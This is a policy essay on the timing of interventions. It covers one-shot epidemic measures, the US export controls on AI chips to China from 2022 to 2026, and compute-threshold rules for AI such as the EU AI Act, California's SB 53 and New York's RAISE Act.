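*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) uses this model to study measures that a government can impose only once and for a limited time. In the paper's main example, the measure blocks four-fifths of transmission and lasts for two infectious periods. Suppose a town of a million people uses it against a disease that keeps people infectious for about a week.

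If the town acts when 1,000 people are infected, R drops to 0.5, and the number infected falls to about 370 after two weeks. The town then lifts the measure, R returns to 2.5, and within five days 1,000 people are infected again. Only about 1,700 more people have caught the disease in the meantime, so over 99% of the town is still susceptible. The epidemic goes on to infect 89% of the town, as it would have without the measure, but a little under three weeks later.

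If the town instead waits until 60% have caught the disease, infections are at their peak, with 23% of the town infected at once. Without a measure, those people would infect many others as the epidemic declined, raising the total from 60% to 89%. The same two-week measure now holds the total to about 77%. That is roughly 120,000 fewer infections than with the early measure, because infections can't start rising again when the measure ends.

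Di Lauro and colleagues give the 2009 influenza pandemic as a real example. Many schools closed after their first case. When they reopened and someone brought the virus back, almost as many pupils were susceptible as before, so the outbreak was likely to be nearly as large as if the school had never closed. The closures did reduce transmission while they lasted. *Back to the Future*, a 2018 review of the lessons of 1918, reports that an 18-day closure in greater Mexico City coincided with a 29–37% fall in transmission. British summer holidays came later in the epidemic and reduced the total number of infections by splitting the epidemic into two smaller peaks.

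The best starting date depends on the aim. To delay infections as much as possible, a government should use its one measure immediately. To lower the peak, it should wait until the number infected matches the height the second wave will reach. To reduce total infections, it should wait even longer, until shortly before the peak.

This mechanism may explain why some of the cities that acted later in 1918 had fewer deaths, a finding Di Lauro and colleagues note from Bootsma and Ferguson's work. It fits the second peaks well. It also fits a pattern Jalali and colleagues describe, in which cities with a severe first wave tended to have a milder second one. It doesn't explain Grand Rapids, which had the lowest peak in the study, because a city that benefits from waiting should have a high peak first.

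### A week too early, a week too late

Britton and Leskelä (2022), in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic*, modelled a lockdown that blocks 75% of transmission. With no lockdown, 94.0% of people in the model eventually catch the disease. A 20-day lockdown starting at the best moment, on day 23.6, reduces this to 75.8%. Starting a week earlier and keeping the same end date extends the lockdown to 27 days, but 90.7% of people then catch the disease.

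In this model, extending a lockdown at its end never increases infections. A 20-day lockdown that started a week early would therefore do no better than 90.7%, and would lose at least four-fifths of the benefit of a well-timed one. The decay curve is a narrow hump, and Britton and Leskelä found that starting too early is about as bad as starting too late.

But few governments would choose the lockdown that minimises total infections, because it barely lowers the peak, from 30.0% of the population infected at once to 28.9%. Britton and Leskelä assume that a fixed share of infected people die, which is unlikely when hospitals are full. A plan designed to lower the peak, at the same total cost, holds it to 7.5%, although 84.3% of people eventually catch the disease.

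For a government that mainly wants to protect its hospitals, starting late is a worse mistake than starting early. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, found that a well-timed 28-day measure cuts the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. Starting a week late barely lowers the peak. Starting a week early also loses much of the benefit, but the second wave is slower and smaller than the first would have been, and the government has time to correct its mistake.

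Timing matters this much because the best moment to start falls while infections are still growing quickly. In Morris and colleagues' example, each person is infectious for 14 days and R starts at 3, so an unchecked outbreak grows about 2.7-fold in a week. If people were infectious for only seven days, it would grow about 7.4-fold, and starting a week early or late would do far more damage. Morris and colleagues suggest adding a weak measure that stays in place throughout. With 14 days of infectiousness, a measure that lowers R by a quarter would reduce early growth to about 1.9-fold a week, making a badly timed lockdown less harmful. They advise governments against aiming for the perfect date because nobody has good enough data to find it.

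### What happens when the measure ends

All of these results assume that the measure must end whether or not the disease is under control, and that nothing else has changed by then. This was roughly true in 1918, when most cities kept their restrictions for only two to eight weeks and no effective vaccine was on the way. In 2020, by contrast, England's government eased its lockdown after cases had fallen, imposed another in November, and began vaccinating people in December. An infection that an earlier lockdown postponed had a fair chance of never happening, so England could gain from acting a week sooner, whereas an American city in 1918 might only have delayed its epidemic.

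Di Lauro and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the government would keep the measure in place if infections stayed as high as they are now, or rose, and would rise further without it. If it would, it can act early. If it would eventually lift the measure even with infections that high, it has a one-shot measure, and should hold it back if the aim is to reduce the peak or the total number of infections. How long a measure can last depends partly on how deadly the disease is. People might accept restrictions for months against Covid that they would have abandoned within weeks against the milder influenza of 2009.

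Even a one-shot measure should come early if people will use the time it gains for something that lasts, such as a vaccine, better treatment or enough contact tracers to contain a small outbreak. A pause in AI development with a fixed end date would also raise the question of whether people would use the time this way. Australia's experience suggests that delaying an epidemic can sometimes help even without a vaccine. Its strict maritime quarantine kept the influenza out until early 1919. By Barro's figures, about 0.3% of Australians died of it between 1918 and 1920, compared with an average of 1.4% across 48 countries.

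## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Delay affects the United States' controls on exporting AI chips to China differently from the way it affects a lockdown, because smuggled chips don't multiply as infections do. One infected passenger slipping past Australia's quarantine could have started an outbreak.

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. Analysts often measure the computing power available to Chinese companies in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022.

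### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. It has tightened them and has also loosened them several times.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Adds slower chips, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
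| December 2024 | Adds the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Adds the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Bureau drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| Summer 2025 | Government allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Tighter, but suspended in November |
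| January 2026 | Bureau considers licences for the H200 case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that foreign subsidiaries still need licences | Clarification |
| November 2026 | Adds data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The first rule, in 2022, allowed exports of slower chips, and Nvidia designed chips that qualified. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the broadest rule and covered even the trained parameters of some closed models. Dropping it left exporters unsure what still applied, so the bureau had to repeat the 2023 rule's section on foreign subsidiaries in 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements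 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026.

The January 2026 change could have mattered more than any of these. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence for the H200, which has the processing power of an H100 and more memory. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. An exporter had to show that shipments of a chip to China and Macau would be no more than half of the chip's US sales, and that American customers would not wait longer for their orders.

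China's government then limited the effect. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China, although it holds some licences.

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting remote access to them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of the bureau's measure of processing performance, according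 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several of them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The recommendation systems that online shops and social networks run are also exempt.

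### Why old chips lose their force

Export controls reduce the flow of new chips into China but don't affect the chips already there, including any delivered before a late rule takes effect. Those older chips count for less over time because frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) need more computing power each year. Delay may therefore reduce the value of the controls less than it first seems to.

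Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI found that it grew four- to five-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. Suppose a company has just enough chips to train a frontier model on the day controls begin, and never gets more. At that growth rate, its chips would supply only a quarter to a fifth of the compute needed for a new frontier model a year later. Growth may have slowed since 2024, so the table includes a lower rate.

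| Time since the last delivery | If needs triple each year | If they grow four-fold | If they grow five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 years | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 years | 4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 years | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

At four-fold annual growth, the company would have to run its chips sixteen times as long to make up for two years of growth, so a three-month training run would take four years.

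A late control is therefore weak at first and gets stronger, provided the frontier keeps advancing. If the controls start in 2023 instead of 2022, the company's computing power in 2026 is three years behind the frontier instead of four. Each year of delay shortens the lag by one year, whatever the growth rate, so the benefit falls linearly even though computing power grows exponentially. If the four-year lag is the full benefit, a one-year delay leaves 75% of it and a two-year delay leaves 50%.

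Controls on renting chips can become effective even faster after a late start. If a data centre in Malaysia stops serving a Chinese customer, the customer keeps the models it has already trained but loses the computing power at once, so the control works before the existing chips age. The November rule gives data centres that already provide this service 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that carries on without one risks "future export restrictions". The bureau is trying to use the supply of new chips to control those already installed. This should work well on an operator that wants to expand, but less well on one that has all the chips it needs.

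### What gets through

All of this assumes that no computing power reaches Chinese companies after the controls begin, and a great deal has.

Chinese companies' stockpiles from before the rules are probably the smallest problem now. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a researcher's estimate that computing power inside China comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips, and chips that arrived legally, either before the controls or under licence. Chips bought before October 2022 can only be part of the legal third, and they have since aged four years.

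Estimates of smuggling have grown. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggested about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

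In autumn 2026 analysts found further signs of chip smuggling in customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the trade at $11 billion or more for 2026 alone, and estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s, well within Epoch AI's range.

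Mismatched trade figures are weak evidence by themselves, because countries record shipments differently and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

It is less clear whether smuggling is still growing. The researcher cited by EconoTimes thought it had peaked by mid-2025, either because enforcement improved or because smugglers got better at hiding shipments. But Nanos and colleagues saw average server prices jump in 2026. Restricted chips have become more expensive inside China, which suggests enforcement has had some effect, though rising demand could also have raised prices.

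The cases that have come to light are small compared with these totals. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each held the usual eight chips, that is about 7,300 chips. The US Department of Justice is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company to which Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Procurement records also show that blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, 2026).

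Some of the chips passed through the United States. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies there that had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Nanos and colleagues think re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

Chinese companies could also get computing power without smuggling chips, by renting it from overseas data centres. These supply about 30% of the computing power available to them, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this rented power to rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. A company whose computing power grew at that rate while the frontier grew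 four-fold would fall about three months further behind in a year, compared with twelve months if its computing power did not grow. Renting alone could therefore have undone three-quarters of the controls' effect, at least for companies that relied on it.

The new rule does not close this route completely. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

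Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, also gets around the controls by reducing the computing power a developer needs. The outputs improve whenever American companies release a better model, so this source of capability does not become outdated. Recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). Chip export controls do not directly prevent distillation, so the companies whose models are being copied have to detect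 and block it.

Domestic production is China's only source of chips that the controls encourage. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to strengthen Beijing's efforts to develop its own chips. The controls have this drawback whenever they are imposed, and imposing them earlier gives Chinese chipmakers an earlier reason to invest.

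So far the downside looks small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Feith's Hudson Institute defence of the controls cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1–2% of America's. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait over a year for the latest chips.

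### The evidence of November 2026

Within days of the new rule, Chinese companies and their suppliers began to report trouble. Much of what they reported is a forecast.

| Company | What had happened by late November | What the company or its staff expect |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Its flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release | Release in early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | It cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia | Twelve months or more between major models instead of six, if it loses all overseas computing power |
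| Tencent | It warned investors of delays | A longer wait for a future Hunyuan model |
| Alibaba | It warned investors of slower expansion | Slower cloud growth until 2028, and Chinese chips for training its next model |
| DeepSeek | Its researchers made an internal estimate of its lag | A lag of nine months behind the best American models instead of three to six, if it loses all access to distillation |

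GLM-5.5, the one late model in the table, is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Z.AI had planned to release it in the month the rule took effect, and a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may delay the model further. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

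The day before the rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the restrictions on an earnings call, "It sets everyone back in China." But he was describing their possible effect on a future model. Executives also have reasons to blame Washington for a delay that might have happened anyway.

Reports such as *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) link the nine-month figure to export controls as well as to the crackdown on distillation. DeepSeek's researchers made the estimate in October, before the remote-access rule, and it describes what would happen if distillation stopped entirely. It does not measure the effect of chip controls so far or forecast the effect of the new rule.

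The clearest effects so far are on financing and deliveries. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. These reactions show that rented computing power mattered to Chinese companies and that the rule has disrupted its supply. It is too early to tell whether the disruption will last or how much it will slow the development of their models.

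### Too late, or too easy to get around?

If no restricted chips had got through since October 2022, Chinese developers would be four years behind in computing power. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that their models were three to six months behind in capability. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the gap as still closing in July 2026. On this evidence, critics can reasonably argue that the controls came too late or let too many chips through.

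But the two lags measure different things. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, and distillation helps them further. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. They might be level or ahead.

Computing power is a better measure of what the controls have done. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips, and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That is about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Chinese companies have plenty of money and many skilled engineers, so it is hard to explain such a small share without the controls. They would also have little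 reason to buy smuggled chips, or rent in Malaysia, if they could get what they needed at home.

The evidence suggests that slow enforcement weakened the controls more than a late start did. Beginning a year earlier, in 2021, would have added at most a year to the lag in computing power, and less if the same routes had stayed open. The rental route stayed open for four years after the first rule, and by the end it supplied nearly a third of the computing power that Chinese companies used. Loosening the controls could have weakened them as much as smuggling did. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing held up in Hong Kong would have nearly matched everything that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered up to the end of 2025.

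If the November rule holds, its effect should start to show in the models that Chinese companies release during 2027. Moonshot's release dates will be a fairly good test, because the company has few data centres of its own and has said how much delay it expects.

### Slowing a rival and reducing harm

The bureau justifies the November rule by the risk that advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The controls reduce harm directly if they keep such a model from a military that would use it in these ways, but a wider gap between American and Chinese models does not in itself improve safety.

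The value of export controls as protection against accidents or misaligned AI depends on two further assumptions, which evidence about chips cannot settle. The first is that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, or would become so with a longer lead instead of using it to go faster. The second is that the controls do more good than the harm they cause by making an agreement with China less likely.

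The calculation about ageing stock also applies only to a race. If the danger instead begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, a developer can get closer to that level with the same old chips as training methods improve. A Chinese developer will reach it some months or years after an American one. The controls then give defenders more time, and the benefit depends on how well they use it.

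Some people also want the lead because it could let American companies slow down together to do more safety work, even without a deal with China. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), who hope for such a slowdown, argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that today's gap is a poor guide to how long it could last, because the gap could change once the Americans slowed down. How it changed would depend on where Chinese capability comes from. A developer that relies on copying American models would have less to copy, while one with its own chips and researchers could keep going and overtake. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention among the things Chinese developers get from the United States, which also include smuggled chips, because it may contribute a great deal and looks comparatively easy to stop.

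## Licensing and reporting rules tied to training compute

Unlike export controls, which restrict who can buy computing power, some laws put duties on anyone who uses a very large amount of it to train one model. These laws measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

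Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before it starts. A compute threshold also exempts most developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The legal think tank LawAI calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" for deciding which models a law should cover, and recommends combining them with other tests.

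### The rules in December 2026

Only two of the five main rules are in force.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Report large training runs and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
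| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Write a safety framework, pay for yearly independent audits | Starts in 2027 |

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's order, signed before any model had used that much compute. President Trump revoked the order a month before the release of Grok 3, the first model above the threshold according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order still set a precedent because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues, it showed that agencies could run a compute-reporting scheme, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer wanted to cheat.

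Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, don't depend on compute.

California's law, SB 53, is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the earlier bill.

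New York's law is similar but more detailed. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, any developer of a model above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Fines for these larger developers go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney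 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### What a licence would add

A reporting rule requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing, while a licensing rule requires it to get permission before training or releasing a model, which the regulator can refuse. New York's law requires large developers to register. As with a licence, they may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts and contains nothing about whether the model is safe.

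The case for requiring permission before training rests on how easily a finished model spreads. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other countries that no copies were left. Barnett concludes that preventing the training would be far cheaper for governments than policing the use.

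*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Three of the four would require licensing or monitoring above one level of training compute and prohibit training above a higher one. The prohibition thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

The closest thing to a licence in American politics is a Senate draft from September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described an earlier House draft that would override them for three years, and neither draft has become law.

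The value of a reporting rule falls in a straight line with delay. If reporting starts a year late, the government misses that year's reports, but the next year's reports are worth about as much as they would have been anyway. A licensing rule can be worth much more for a particular dangerous model, but it is worth nothing for that model once the developer has released the weights.

### How a fixed threshold ages

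Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, a trend known as algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a capability that first required compute C₀ requires C₀/g^t after t years. The table applies this to a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until it takes 10^25 | Time until it takes 10^24 |
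|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

All of these rates have some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to six-fold a year, citing a 2024 study, and Barnett cites estimates from three-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked the trend by comparing what later models achieved with the same training budget. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4. Three-fold a year is a reasonable working figure, but it is too uncertain for planning to the nearest year.

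The rate may also depend on who trains the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. A developer with a modest budget would therefore gain less than the headline rate suggests, and dangerous capabilities would reach small developers more slowly than the table implies.

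A much faster rate often appears in the same discussions. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

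This is the cost of running a model, and it can't go into the table above. A company can cut its running costs by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual. Running costs still matter to a training threshold because compute used to run a model can partly replace compute used to train it.

### Compute spent after training

A model often does better if it works longer on each question, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing threshold rules all count training compute, and that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses when it runs. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does extra work on each question. If the training compute needed for a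 capability falls three-fold each year, that saving would age a threshold by more than four years at once. The real saving will vary a lot between tasks.

The user has to pay for the extra work every time, which used to provide some protection. But if running costs fall 13-fold each year, a hundred times the usual work costs less than the usual work did two years earlier.

New York's law closes part of the gap by counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does after the original training run. Counting the compute used at run time is harder, because users decide how long to run a model after its training has finished. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models on both kinds of compute. With T for training compute, I for the compute used at run time, and weights a and b, the score would be

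$$S = a \log T + b \log I$$

With equal weights, using a hundred times less training compute and a hundred times more run-time compute would leave the score unchanged. The score probably tracks capability better than training compute alone, but a regulator would have to choose the weights and guess the run-time compute before anyone had used the model. Barnett mentions a more practical safeguard. If dangerous results require a great deal of run-time compute, only large data centres can produce them, and governments could monitor those centres.

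### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

How much the ageing of a compute threshold matters depends on the law's purpose. Suppose the aim is to control one dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If building that capability takes 10^27 FLOP at first, and the requirement falls three-fold a year, a law requiring a licence above 10^26 FLOP covers every attempt for 2.1 years. After that, developers can build it without a licence. A law that starts a year late has 1.1 years left, or about half of its full benefit, and one that starts after 2.1 years has none. As with ageing chips, the benefit falls linearly with delay although the underlying trend is exponential, but here it soon reaches zero.

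Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, which is direct evidence that capabilities spread quickly. Models of that size usually fall far below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twenty-eighth of the threshold.

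If the aim is to monitor the leading developers' newest models, the 10^26 threshold continues to cover them, because the largest training runs grow about five-fold a year. But it also covers too many other models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though it was originally meant to cover a handful.

A compute threshold is therefore a poor long-term defence against a known danger, but a fairly durable way to keep track of the frontier. Current laws mostly use thresholds for tracking, while advocates of licensing usually want them as a defence.

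### Can lawmakers keep the threshold current?

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. State officials must report on theirs every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, and include any changes they recommend. A threshold meant to follow a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would have to fall to about 10^24 by 2029, while one meant to follow the frontier would have to rise to about 6 × 10^28. These differ by a factor of about 50,000, so a law with both aims needs two thresholds.

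Lowering the threshold also works only for a while. Each reduction extends the rules to more developers with less money and fewer legal staff, and Barnett notes that the approach fails if a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

If a threshold were set in dollars, the amount of compute needed to reach it would rise as computing got cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the think tank CNAS that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price, $100 million would buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. New York's original bill had a floor of $100 million, but the legislature removed it in March 2026 to match California.

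Capability tests address the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. European regulators can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk based on its capabilities (Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models*). California's law can't cover models below its threshold of 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below that threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. But tests come after training and find only the problems that testers look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes keeping compute as the trigger and using test results to adjust the threshold, with an expert panel to revise it quickly.

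Rules can also apply to companies instead of models. Such rules should stay effective for longer, because the list of leading developers changes more slowly than training methods do. The rules in California, New York and Illinois are only partly company-based. They apply a revenue test only to companies that already qualify because of a 10^26 model, so a small model that a large company distils from a bigger one can still fall outside them. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the March amendments also removed these. A fully company-level rule would cover everything a leading developer builds, but it would still miss a new group with little revenue and a dangerous model, which is the case that matters most when compute needs are falling.

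### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Rinehart (2025) argues that if thresholds go out of date this fast, perhaps legislators should wait until they know what they are regulating. The argument uses the idea of a real option from finance. A company that could build a factory, but doesn't have to, owns something valuable because it can wait to see whether demand appears. A legislature with an unpassed bill has the same kind of option, which it uses up by passing the bill.

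Suppose, for example, that a danger has an even chance of being real, and that a licensing law would bring a benefit of 100 if it is and a cost of 80 if it isn't. Passing the law now is worth 10 on average. If a year's wait would reveal the truth and do no harm, waiting would be worth 50, because the legislature would pass the law only if it was needed. Waiting is better as long as the delay destroys less than 80% of the law's benefit. In the licensing example above, a year's delay destroys about half.

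Rinehart adds that AI is still regulated during the wait. American agencies already have more than 500 AI-related rules, standards and other documents, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. Rinehart concedes that waiting hurts companies, which have to plan without knowing what the law will be.

Regulators also risk targeting the wrong thing. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes how the drafters of the EU AI Act first aimed at particular uses of AI, then added thresholds when general-purpose models took over, and then had to adjust again when developers began to rely on run-time compute. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had similar trouble, and that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive AI law. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* gives an older example from the early days of steam trains, when the authorities worried that passengers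 would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

The option argument depends on a mistaken law being hard to undo. If the legislature could repeal it after a year, at a total cost of 20 instead of 80, passing the law now would be worth 40. Waiting would then be better only if the delay destroyed less than 20% of the benefit, so a delay that destroyed half would be a mistake. The Regulatory Review article makes the same point without the numbers, calling it a fallacy that governments get only one shot. It also acknowledges that institutions tend to leave old rules alone. New York's experience is mildly encouraging, because the legislature rewrote its law nine months before the law was due to take effect.

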